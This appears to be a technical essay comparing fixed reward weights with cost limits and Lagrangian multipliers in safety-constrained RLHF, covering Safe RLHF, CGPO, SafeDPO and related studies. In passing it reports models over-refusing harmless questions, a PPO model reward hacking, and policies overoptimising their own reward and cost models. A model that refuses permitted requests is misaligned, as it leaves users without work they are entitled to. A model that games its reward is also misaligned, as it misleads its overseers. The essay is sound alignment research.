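Strong duality doesn't need the KL penalty. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved it for reinforcement learning more generally, given bounded rewards and Slater's condition. Their proof relies on mixing policies, which makes the set of achievable reward and cost values convex. This is consistent with Szepesvári, because strong duality concerns values and doesn't guarantee that a weight leads to the right policy. In the version without the KL penalty, the lowest bound is 2, at λ = 0.5, and the best reward within the limit is also 2. Yet a policy that always gives the harmful answer scores 2 at that weight and breaks the limit. Adding the KL penalty fixes this by guaranteeing that only one policy has the highest score.

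So in the ideal problem, a fixed weight can give developers as good a model as a constraint can. The constraint lets them state the goal as a level of harm and leave an algorithm to find the corresponding weight. Paternain and colleagues likewise argue for constraints because, although weights and thresholds trace the same front, the relation between them isn't simple and the threshold is often much easier to specify. If Safe RLHF does better than fixed weights in an experiment, the cause must be the particular weights in the comparison or some departure from the ideal problem.

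Huang and colleagues use the equivalence to avoid adjusting λ during training. They score a sample of the reference model's responses, calculate from the scores which λ would meet the constraints, and then train the model once with λ fixed at that value. The developer still sets the constraints, but training uses an ordinary weighted sum.

Guessing the weight is harder, because equal changes in it can have very different effects. In the three-response example, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the average cost by about 2 points, while raising it from 5 to 6 lowers it by only 0.07. Chittepu and colleagues found something similar with a real model, Llama-3.2-3B. They generated 20 answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest R − λC, and calculated the λ needed to meet each of a series of limits.

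| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Not achievable |

Tightening the limit from −4.00 to −4.25 nearly tripled the weight, and tightening it again to −4.50 multiplied the weight by ten. A developer setting the weight by hand could try many values between 2 and 17 and see the average cost change by less than 0.15.

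*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies the same problem for developers who want a set of models spread along the front. It confirms that under a KL penalty each weight gives one solution and every point on the front can be reached with some weight. But evenly spaced weights leave some stretches of the front crowded and others nearly empty. The paper's method trains with a few weights, measures the distances between the resulting outcomes, and uses those distances to choose the next weights. It applies the KL penalty to both objectives and uses weights that add up to one. Changing the weight therefore also changes how strongly the penalty counts against the reward, so the sweep may not give the same policies as raising ν at a fixed β.

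### Where the equivalence breaks down

**Limited networks.** The formula for q_λ assumes that the policy can give any response to any prompt with any probability. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing its behaviour on one can change its behaviour on others. Averaging the parameters of two networks also doesn't produce a mix of their behaviours. The set of outcomes a network can reach may therefore be non-convex.

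Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network can learn only to always give the full harmful answer, always give the vague partial answer, or always refuse. If the limit on average cost is −1, the partial answer is the best policy, with a reward of −0.5, but no weight leads to it, as the earlier example showed. The lowest upper bound is 0, the reward of a mix that this network can't produce, so there is a duality gap of 0.5. An algorithm that adjusts λ during training isn't guaranteed to find the partial answer either, because it still trains on a weighted sum at each step.

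Paternain and colleagues prove that the possible gap grows in proportion to the network's approximation error, which measures how far the network falls short of matching an arbitrary policy. They tested this on an agent that had to reach a goal while almost always avoiding an unsafe bridge. The gap grew when they made the agent treat larger groups of positions as identical, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn a successful policy. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), a paper on training language models to write database queries, includes a related theorem that the gap vanishes if the network can represent every policy, so the complicated relation between parameters and behaviour doesn't by itself create a gap.

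For a large language model, the error may be small, but it is hard to measure. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* points out that calculating the weight in advance, as Huang and colleagues do, relies on an ideal policy that a real network may be unable to reach. A developer could get around a dent in the trade-off curve by training two models and randomly splitting requests between them. Szepesvári warns, though, that deliberate randomness can be hard to justify to people who want decisions to be reproducible and explainable. Language models already sample their answers, but a developer might still struggle to defend randomly sending some users to a more harmful model.

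**Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches q_λ. The result then depends on the Starting point, the learning rate and which signal the policy learns first, as well as on the weight. A fixed weight at least keeps the policy's target steady, whereas an adjustable weight keeps changing it.

That movement can prevent training from settling. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates this with a simplified problem in which one variable is updated to raise a product and the other to lower it. When these are single numbers x and y, each step adds αy to x and subtracts αx from y. The solution is at zero, but each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the pair circles outwards and is about 145 times as far from zero after 1,000 steps. The average over many steps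 can still be close to the solution, and standard guarantees for this kind of training cover only such averages. But developers deploy the final model, which may be at a bad point in the cycle.

Szepesvári ran a small simulation without a KL penalty in which the best policy chose each of two actions half the time. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between always choosing one action and always choosing the other. The policy settled when the multiplier changed faster. The KL penalty in RLHF should dampen such swings, but a developer can't assume that the last model from training has the weight and average cost that the theory predicts.

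**Imperfect scores.** The equivalence between a fixed weight and a limit on cost concerns the scores from the reward and cost models, which only approximate helpfulness and harm. The ideal problem optimizes over every possible response from the start. In practice, the policy may begin producing a kind of response that the reward model overrates only late in training, and a fixed weight and a limit then behave differently.

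Suppose the policy finds a response that has a cost of 3 and that the reward model wrongly gives a reward of 10. At a fixed weight of 0.83, this response scores 7.5, while the partial answer scores only 2.3. The policy would shift towards it and exceed the cost limit. An adjustable multiplier would then rise, and above about 2.1 the partial answer would score higher again. A cost limit can therefore contain some of the harm from errors in the reward model. It doesn't help if the cost model mistakes a harmful response for a safe one.

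Overoptimisation also makes the best weight depend on how long training lasts. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. When they trained on either reward alone, a separate measure of quality rose at first and then fell. They call the reward score at which quality starts to fall a proxy point. The quality measure combined other automatic scores, so it didn't directly test what people prefer.

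They then fitted a surface to the results from both rewards and found that the best pair of scores differed from the proxy points for each reward alone. A developer who sets a limit by studying one reward in isolation may therefore need to change it after adding another.

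## Setting a limit on cost and letting training find the weight

Safe RLHF searches during training for the weight that meets a stated limit on average cost. Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights and judged all seven inferior. In the ideal problem, a well-chosen fixed weight would have done as well, so the difference in results needs explaining.

### The algorithm

Dai and colleagues start from a stricter goal than the one they train on. They would like the highest average reward with no positive cost for any response to any prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response, so they limit the average instead:

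maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0.

The developer picks a margin d, and the average cost must be −d or lower. With d = 0 the average cost can be as high as zero, and with d = 3 it can be no higher than −3.

They then combine the reward and the limit into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = average R − λ(average C + d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training alternates between updating the policy to raise L and updating λ to lower it. If the average cost is above the threshold, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers L. If the average cost is below the threshold, reducing λ lowers L. PPO moves the policy towards a higher R − λC, and then the algorithm adjusts λ using a moving average of recent costs.

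The paper's appendix gives the rule for λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average C + d),

where α is a step size. In other words, each update multiplies λ by e^(αλ(average C + d)). Working with the logarithm means λ can shrink but never reach zero or turn negative. The extra λ on the right comes from differentiating λ(average C + d) with respect to ln λ. It makes a small λ slow to react: with α = 0.01, d = 0 and an average cost of 2, one update raises λ by 2% if it is 1, but by only 0.2% if it is 0.1.

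In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, a weight of about 0.83 gave an average cost of zero. Suppose λ starts at 0.5, α is 1, and the policy adapts fully to each new λ before the next update.

| Updates so far | λ | Average cost | Next change to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | Up |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.21 | Up |
| 2 | 0.86 | −0.08 | Down |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.05 | Up |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.03 | Down |

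λ overshoots slightly and then closes in on 0.83. Dai and colleagues used an α of 0.01 in their first round and 0.04 afterwards, so λ moved far more slowly. Their policy also took only a small step between updates instead of adapting fully.

An adjustable λ deals with one problem of hand-set weights, which is that they have to be reset when the cost model's scale changes. If a retrained cost model multiplied every cost by ten, a developer using ν would have to notice the change and divide ν by ten. With a threshold of zero, the algorithm would reduce λ to a tenth of its old value on its own, though the developer would still have to change a threshold of −3 to −30. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses an adjustable λ for models that control robots, and also normalises reward and cost separately before applying it.

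Two details of the policy update matter for the comparison with fixed weights. First, Dai and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, which stops a large multiplier from producing outsized updates. At λ = 3, for example, the reward gets a quarter of the weight and the cost three quarters. Second, they attach half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. The policy therefore trains on

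(R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) × log(π / π_ref).

Multiplying through by 1 + λ shows that the KL coefficient relative to R is (β/2)(1 + λ), which grows with λ. It is 0.6β at λ = 0.2, β at λ = 1, and 2β at λ = 3.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. It was small enough to run the whole procedure on and produced harmful and harmless answers in roughly equal numbers. In each of three rounds, the team collected responses from the latest model, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the algorithm. The second and third rounds also used the red-teaming prompts. The team set the threshold at 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

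The test prompts covered the 14 categories of harm and included a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. Annotators flagged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses as harmful, but 2.45% of those from the final model, Beaver-v3. The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare the models in pairs, and converted the results to Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. The last column gives the win rate that each gain implies on the usual Elo scale.

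| Quality | Judge | Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | People | 363.86 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268.31 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | People | 237.98 | 80% |

These gains are large, but they come from the whole procedure, not just the adjustable weight. Three rounds of fresh labels, new scoring models and prompts aimed at the model's weak spots would probably have helped a fixed-weight method too, and the researchers didn't run one through all three rounds. They do report that by the third round the model was safe enough that training mostly kept harmlessness steady, as it should with an adjustable weight.

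In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained their own Safe RLHF model as a baseline and reproduced the safety gain but not the helpfulness gain. Five annotators rated two responses to each of 100 test questions. They rated 43% of the starting model's responses safe and 86.8% helpful, compared with 93.2% safe and 49.7% helpful for the Safe RLHF model. Kim and colleagues told the annotators to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, so a clear answer to a dangerous question could count as helpful and a refusal would not. They attribute the discrepancy with the earlier result to a different notion of helpfulness in the original dataset. The claim that Safe RLHF improves both qualities at once therefore depends quite a lot on the definition of helpfulness.

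### Seven fixed weights

For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained on R − νC with ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Dai and colleagues still found the improvements worse than Safe RLHF's. They credit the adjustable multiplier, which shrinks once the model meets the limit and so avoids pushing harmlessness too far.

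An obvious objection is that Dai and colleagues spaced their weights too far apart, trying nothing between 0.5 and 1 or between 1 and 2. In the three-response example, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 lowers the average cost from 0.78 to −0.36, so a developer who tried only those two values would land well above or well below the threshold of zero.

But a coarse grid of weights can only explain a poor balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, not a model that is worse on both. In the ideal problem, every positive weight gives a policy on the Pareto front, though perhaps not at the point the developer wanted. If Safe RLHF beat the model trained at ν = 1 on both measures, that model wasn't on the front. The cause would have to be in the training or the judging, and trying ν = 1.3 wouldn't have fixed it.

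One candidate is the KL penalty. The paper lists settings for the three rounds of Safe RLHF but not for the fixed-weight runs. If those runs used the ordinary RLHF formula, their KL coefficient β stayed at 0.1 whatever ν was. At ν = 100, the penalty would then have been about 50 times weaker, relative to the scores, than under Safe RLHF's formula with its multiplier λ at 100. A policy trained that way could easily exploit errors in the cost model, and its poor results would be weak evidence about fixed weights in general. At ν = 1 the two formulas agree. But Safe RLHF's λ could fall below 1 during training, which loosens the penalty and lets the policy move further from the reference model. That might have improved both scores, and a developer could get the same benefit with a fixed weight by lowering β.

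The path that λ takes could also matter. Suppose λ starts at 1 and falls to 0.3 as responses become safer. The policy first learns mainly to avoid harm and then to be more helpful. If training stops before the policy converges, the result may differ from what a constant λ of either 1 or 0.3 would have produced. This would be an advantage of adjusting the weight, but it would come from the schedule, not the limit itself.

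The schedule depends partly on the step sizes. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the λ that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the policy is inside the limit and as high as allowed if it is outside. λ takes intermediate values only because the algorithm takes small steps while the policy is changing. A developer who doubled α would therefore get a different schedule for the same limit.

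*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares adaptive and fixed multipliers more cleanly, though on simulated control tasks rather than language. It applies both to the same trained network, so differences in training can't explain the results, which are mixed. On CarGoal, the adaptive multiplier lowered the average rate of violations by 0.023 but also lowered the reward, which may just be a different point on the same trade-off. On HalfCheetah, the fixed multiplier was so weak that the network behaved almost as if it had none. A fixed weight can lose a comparison like this simply because its value was badly chosen.

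The Pareto front in the theory is defined by scores from the reward and cost models, but Dai and colleagues compared models by GPT-4's verdicts. A policy can be on the front by one measure and well inside it by the other. They also instructed GPT-4, when judging harmlessness, to favor answers that followed the user's instructions, which would count against a model that had learned to refuse under a high ν.

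Kim and colleagues found that scores can differ greatly between two sets of reward and cost models. They scored their Safe RLHF model with a published reward and cost model nearly identical to the ones used to train it. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 was the best method tested, it got 10 for helpfulness and their own method got 1.3. The lead disappeared when they used reward and cost models trained on data from all three of the original rounds, or used GPT as the judge. They conclude that Safe RLHF had overoptimised its own reward and cost models, which the limit on average cost evidently didn't prevent.

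Finally, the policy, reward model and cost model all came from LLaMA-7B, and the paper mentions no repeated runs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) has since extended the method to models that process images, where it did better overall than several existing alignment methods. That makes it less likely that Safe RLHF works only on Alpaca, but it doesn't show that the method would beat a well-tuned ν.

A convincing test would fix ν at the value where λ settled, train again with the same KL formula, and repeat both kinds of run several times. Dai and colleagues report no such experiment. Their results show that guessing ν to within a factor of about two may not be good enough, which supports their practical complaint. But they don't show that a fixed weight can't match a limit, and on that point I trust the theory more than seven single runs.

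### Later comparisons

The most useful outside evidence compares Safe RLHF with fixed-weight RLHF only indirectly, through a third method. In *Sequential Preference Optimization*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with their own method and used GPT-4 to judge them against both Safe RLHF and fixed-weight RLHF. They trained on the Peking University group's data, which they had modified to make helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more. The table gives their method's win rates, so a lower number means a stronger opponent.

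| Model size | Test set | Against Safe RLHF | Against fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HH-helpful | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| 7B | AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| 7B | HH-harmless | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| 7B | SafeRLHF test (harmlessness) | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 13B | HH-helpful | 82.8% | 85.3% |
| 13B | AlpacaEval (helpfulness) | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| 13B | HH-harmless | 53.1% | 75.0% |
| 13B | SafeRLHF test (harmlessness) | 51.3% | 78.9% |

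On the 7B model, the two methods were nearly equal. On the 13B model, they were about equally helpful, but the fixed-weight model did far worse on harmlessness. Lou and colleagues ran both methods at default settings, so they had not tuned ν for either model. Perhaps the default weight happened to suit the 7B model but not the 13B model, while the adjustable multiplier worked for both. That would favour Safe RLHF, though the evidence is one training run for each method and size, and comparisons with a third method.

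*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) separates two things that Safe RLHF changes together. It keeps the limit and most of the training procedure but removes the adjustable multiplier. The policy maximises

average R − ν · max(0, average C − threshold),

with ν fixed. The cost has no influence while a batch's average is within the limit, and counts in full once the average exceeds it.

This makes ν much easier to choose, because it only has to be high enough. In the ideal version of the three-response example, any ν above about 0.83 gives exactly the policy that the limit calls for. Under the ordinary weighted sum, a developer who guessed 2 would push the average cost down to −1.25 and lose more than half the reward. With the new penalty, the same guess does no harm, because lowering the average cost below the limit doesn't improve the objective. However, the penalty switches on and off abruptly,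 and since each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the average cost, it will sometimes switch by mistake. Even so, the formula lets a developer combine a limit on cost with a hand-set weight.

### CGPO

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) make a complaint much like Dai and colleagues' about the usual way of training one model for many tasks. They write that developers often set the weights on reward models and data by "human intuition", and that the result "does not generalize". Their alternative, CGPO (constrained generative policy optimisation), uses limits without a multiplier.

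They argue against a single weighted sum mainly because the right balance depends on the prompt. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work for ordinary questions but reward risky answers to dangerous questions. CGPO therefore sorts prompts into five tasks: general chat, following precise instructions, mathematics and programming, keeping users engaged, and handling harmful requests. Each task uses one of three reward models, such as a safety model for harmful requests and a helpfulness model for chat and mathematics. This resembles the switch in Llama 2, except that the task alone determines which reward model applies.

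Judges then check each response for specific faults and return a pass or a fail. Some are simple programs that compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, run code against tests, or check more than 30 kinds of instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs. Others are language models that look for false claims, unsafe content or refusals of harmless requests. Each task has its own set of judges, and a response that fails any of them counts as a violation. The aim is for every response to pass, whereas Safe RLHF lets a very safe response offset a harmful one.

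Xu and colleagues propose three ways to train on these verdicts:

- CRPG sets the reward of a failing response to zero. A passing response gets the estimated probability that it is better than a baseline response, from the same sigmoid that Fu and colleagues used.
- CODPO pairs the highest-scoring response that passed with the lowest-scoring one that failed, and trains the policy to prefer the first.
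- CRRAFT discards failing responses and any that stray too far from the reference model. It then trains the policy to imitate the best one left, with more emphasis if its score is high.

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a maths problem, and the reward model scores the wrong one 0.9 and the two correct ones 0.7 and 0.4. Ordinary training would teach the policy to prefer the wrong answer. CRPG changes the scores to 0, 0.7 and 0.4 and subtracts their mean, which leaves −0.37, 0.33 and 0.03, so the wrong answer becomes less likely. Nobody has to choose a penalty for mistakes, because a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its original score.

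The researchers tested this on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Every method in the table started from a model that had already had some preference training. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's chat responses beat those of a version of GPT-4. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, given here without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused | AlpacaEval 2 | HumanEval |
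|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3% | 16% | 13.3% | 15% |
| PPO | 3% | 12% | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| CGPO with CRPG | 5% | 4% | 25.9% | 76% |
| CGPO with CRRAFT | 2% | 12% | 43.2% | 70% |
| CGPO with CODPO | 1% | 24% | 18.1% | 57% |

PPO's score on HumanEval collapsed, which Xu and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. The same model solved 66% of the problems when the prompt included four worked examples, so it could still program. Without any judges, CRPG's programming scores on prompts without examples also fell sharply after about 180 training steps. The judges therefore seem to be much of the reason the full method avoided the collapse, since treating each task separately didn't prevent it.

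The experiment doesn't test whether weights tuned by intuition generalise, however, because the PPO baseline used one reward model trained on all the preference data merged together, not a weighted sum of several. CGPO also keeps some hand-set weights. At each step it calculates an update for every task and adds them up using preset weights, which the researchers mention adapting automatically as future work. For each task, they also chose the limit on divergence from the reference model and the number of responses per prompt.

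The trade-off between safety and refusal also remains. Going from CRPG to CODPO cuts unsafe responses from 5% to 1% but raises wrongful refusals from 4% to 24%. The reward models and judges are the same, so the choice of training rule sets the balance that a weight would otherwise set. A developer would struggle to predict this effect from the rules themselves.

### Training directly on preferences

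Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a policy that keeps generating new responses during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs none of this. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives R = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z. The Z term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can train the policy straight from labelled pairs by minimising

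−log σ(β log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))).

Ordinary DPO handles one kind of preference. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) adds a safety constraint and reports higher rewards than a safe RLHF method under the same constraint. SafeDPO and Sequential Preference Optimization also build on DPO, but use quite different replacements for the weight.

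Kim and colleagues return to the strict goal that Dai and colleagues gave up, where no response is unsafe. SafeDPO treats an unsafe response as having a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy never gives it. The method needs only helpfulness comparisons and safe/unsafe labels, and changes the pairs before training:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
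- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

In the three-response example with β = 1, the ideal SafeDPO policy gives the partial answer about 95% of the time, the refusal 5%, and the harmful answer never. The limit of zero on average cost allowed the harmful answer 36% of the time. SafeDPO in effect puts an infinite weight on crossing the line between safe and unsafe, and no weight on being any safer than that. It therefore treats a response that annotators narrowly considered unsafe as just as unacceptable as instructions for a massacre. The developer no longer chooses ν or λ, but the decision about harm now depends entirely on the labelling instructions.

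SafeDPO adds one number, a margin Δ that widens the gap training aims for between a safe response and an unsafe one. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged, since that policy never gives unsafe responses. *BSO* (2026) describes the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. The margin can still affect training that doesn't reach the best policy. Values from 0 to 20 kept the share of harmless responses high, but a margin of 50 made the model less helpful. When the researchers added a margin of 10 to ordinary DPO on helpfulness data, the harmless share rose from 38.6% to 51.6% and helpfulness fell slightly, much as they would with a higher weight on harm.

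On the main test set, the cost model rated 97.2% of SafeDPO's responses harmless. Helpfulness was 4.86 on a scale where the starting model scored 0 and DPO on helpfulness data scored 10. Kim and colleagues also tested two methods from Huang and colleagues at several fixed values of λ. With one, raising λ from 0.15 to 1.0 increased the harmless share from 48.4% to 87.9% but cut helpfulness from 5.35 to 0.85. With the other, raising λ from 0.1 to 2.0 only increased the harmless share from 40.5% to 49.8%. The same λ evidently has very different effects in two closely related methods. SafeDPO looks better than any of these settings if safety comes first, but Kim and colleagues tested nothing between 0.15 and 1.0, where the first method might have struck a reasonable balance.

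SafeDPO's strict line also leads it to refuse more harmless questions. On XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4%, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. On the benchmark's 200 unsafe prompts, all of SafeDPO's responses were harmless, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's. A hospital or a children's service might accept that trade-off, but SafeDPO makes it hard to choose a balance between the two.

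Sequential Preference Optimization trains on one quality at a time. In the version with conflicting data, Lou and colleagues first ran ordinary DPO for helpfulness, which gave a policy π₁. In the second round they wanted to improve harmlessness while keeping the average helpfulness reward above a threshold. The best policy for that problem has the form

π₂ ∝ π₁ · e^((αR₁ + R₂)/β),

where R₁ is the helpfulness reward, R₂ is the harmlessness reward, and α is a multiplier on the helpfulness constraint (not the step size in Safe RLHF). In principle, the threshold determines α. In the main experiments, however, the researchers never set a threshold. They fixed α at 0.1, so the method began with a constraint and ended up with a hand-set weight.

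They also tried other values on the 7B model and scored the results with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. Higher is better on both scores.

| α | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 0.05 | 6.53 | 1.30 |
| 0.1 | 6.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 6.93 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 7.05 | −0.74 |
| 0.7 | 7.13 | −1.42 |

At the top of the table, raising α from 0 to 0.05 more than quadrupled helpfulness. This is surprising because, under the formula, the change should barely affect the balance. The first-round policy π₁ is itself proportional to π₀ · e^(R₁/β), where π₀ is the model before either round, so substituting it into the formula gives helpfulness a total weight of 1 + α, against 1 for harmlessness. Without the extra term, the second round of training must have erased much of what the policy learned in the first, and adding even a small term somehow prevented this. Raising α beyond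 0.05 increased helpfulness very little and reduced harmlessness a lot.

The order of the rounds also mattered. On the original data, Lou and colleagues trained for harmlessness first, but they reversed the order on the modified data to avoid overfitting to harmlessness. They also describe a version that adjusts α during training to keep the earlier reward near a stated threshold, similar to how Safe RLHF adjusts λ.

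## What the limit leaves for developers to decide

A developer who limits average cost has to choose the limit instead of ν. Dai and colleagues, who used limits of zero and −3, describe the margin d as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. But policies with the same average cost can differ a lot in how often they give harmful responses, and a limit of −3 means little with a different cost model.

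### What a threshold means

Unlike a limit of −3, a limit of zero doesn't have to change when the cost model's scale does, but it depends on what annotators call unsafe. Safe RLHF's annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* labelled a response unsafe if it contained information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user wanted it for. It compared the two cost models on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy. The Safe RLHF cost model rated 94 of them safe, and the newer model rated 786 safe. Human experts agreed with 714 of those 786, so the Safe RLHF cost model rated at least 628 acceptable responses unsafe. The comparison favours the newer model, because it was trained on the same kind of data as the test set, which included many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). Still, a developer who enforced a limit of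 zero with the Safe RLHF cost model on these prompts would be training the policy to avoid responses that people accepted.

The paper attributes the misclassification to the ranking term in the Safe RLHF loss. In its toy example with five responses, the ranking pushes a safe response to a cost of 0.1, which counts as unsafe, because it is slightly more harmful than another safe one. But that calculation counts each response's safety label only once, while the Safe RLHF loss counts both responses' labels in every comparison. When the toy example counts labels the same way, the response gets a cost of −0.45 and stays on the safe side. Sensitivity to particular words seems a more likely cause. For example, the Safe RLHF cost model rated a refusal unsafe when the refusal called a request "dangerous and unethical".

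A threshold other than zero is harder to interpret. For a single response, a cost of −3 means roughly a 5% chance that an annotator would call it unsafe. But an average cost of −3 doesn't mean that 5% of responses are unsafe. If a fifth of responses have a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −5, the average is −3 and about 20% are unsafe.

The developer also has to know which averages the policy can reach. When Chittepu and colleagues picked the best of 20 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, only limits between about −3.5 and −4.5 both had an effect and could be met, and finding that range required scoring a sample of answers.

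### Thresholds found by experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues chose thresholds by measuring where more reward stopped helping. Their GPT-2 experiments, described earlier, used conversations from the DailyDialog collection and two rewards: METEOR, which scores similarity of wording, and a score for matching intent. The researchers used the pair of scores at which quality peaked as thresholds, and compared several ways to train towards them.

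| Method | Goal | Requirement for the two rewards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Equal to the thresholds | Approximately hit both, with the best final quality |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | At least the thresholds | Overshot on intent, with slightly lower final quality |
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted rewards | At most the thresholds | Stayed below both, but training was less stable |

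ξ-PPO lets the weight on a reward turn negative. If the METEOR score overshoots its threshold, training pushes it back down, which an ordinary weighted sum with positive weights never does.

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO both beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The researchers had chosen those weights from ten trial runs, but they had also needed ten runs to find the thresholds, so the constraints saved no tuning. They did make the length of training matter less. When the team trained for three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO held up better than PPO.

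Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that adjusting the weights during training helps in itself, because even the best fixed weights might not lead to the right policy. In the ideal problem, the KL penalty ensures that they do, so the gap seems more likely to come from poorly tuned weights or unfinished training.

The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but leveled off sooner. When they were 10% too high, training kept increasing both rewards past the point where they were useful, which hurt quality. Thresholds found by studying each reward separately also did worse than thresholds found by studying the two together.

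To avoid the ten preliminary runs, the researchers tried searching for thresholds within a single run. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which starts with three candidate pairs of thresholds, trains the policy to reach each pair, measures the quality, and uses the results to propose better pairs. This took 256,000 steps, twice as many as an ordinary run but far fewer than ten runs, and the final quality was good. But few pairs of thresholds were achievable in this task, so the starting candidates may already have included a good one. In one run, the search settled on a pair that was better than similar pairs but not the best overall.

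GPT-2 was small and dated even in 2023, and the rewards were simple, so the 10% figure probably doesn't carry over to a modern assistant. All of these methods also need a separate measure of quality, which is a bigger obstacle. Moskovitz and colleagues could calculate theirs automatically. For helpfulness and harm, a developer would probably have to stop training from time to time and ask people to rate the responses.

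### What an average hides

In the earlier example with a KL penalty, the best policy under a limit of zero still gives the harmful answer 36% of the time, because safe answers offset harmful ones in the average cost. Tightening the limit to −1 lowers the harmful share to about 6% but raises refusals from 7% to 19%. The policy can lower its average cost by refusing instead of giving a safe partial answer, even though both have costs below zero.

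Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, distinguish three kinds of limit:

- An average constraint limits the mean score, as in Safe RLHF.
- A uniform constraint applies to every response to every prompt. They consider this difficult to achieve in practice.
- A chance constraint limits how often responses may miss the required score.

A chance constraint, such as allowing at most 5% of responses to have a cost above zero, suits the example much better. The best policy under that constraint gives the harmful answer 5% of the time, the partial answer 90% and the refusal 5%. To get the harmful share down to 5% with a limit on average cost, the developer would have to set the limit at about −1.05, and the policy would refuse 20% of the time.

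The same algorithm can enforce a chance constraint if the developer replaces the cost with 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The average cost is then the share of unsafe responses, which doesn't change when the cost model is rescaled. But all unsafe responses count equally, as with SafeDPO, so a developer might need a separate, much lower limit for the worst kinds of harm. The cost model's errors on responses it scores near zero also matter more.

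### Allowing for sampling error

A policy can also meet a limit on the training prompts by luck and miss it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average C + K × (standard deviation of C) ≤ threshold.

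K depends on the number of samples and on the confidence the developer wants. After training, the policy answers the prompts that were set aside, and has to pass the test

average C + t × (standard deviation of C) / √n ≤ threshold,

where n is the number of answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can fall back on the old one.

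For 90% confidence, t is about 1.28. If costs have a standard deviation of 5 and the threshold is zero, a policy passes with an average cost of about −0.10 or lower when tested on 4,000 answers, or about −0.65 or lower when tested on 100.

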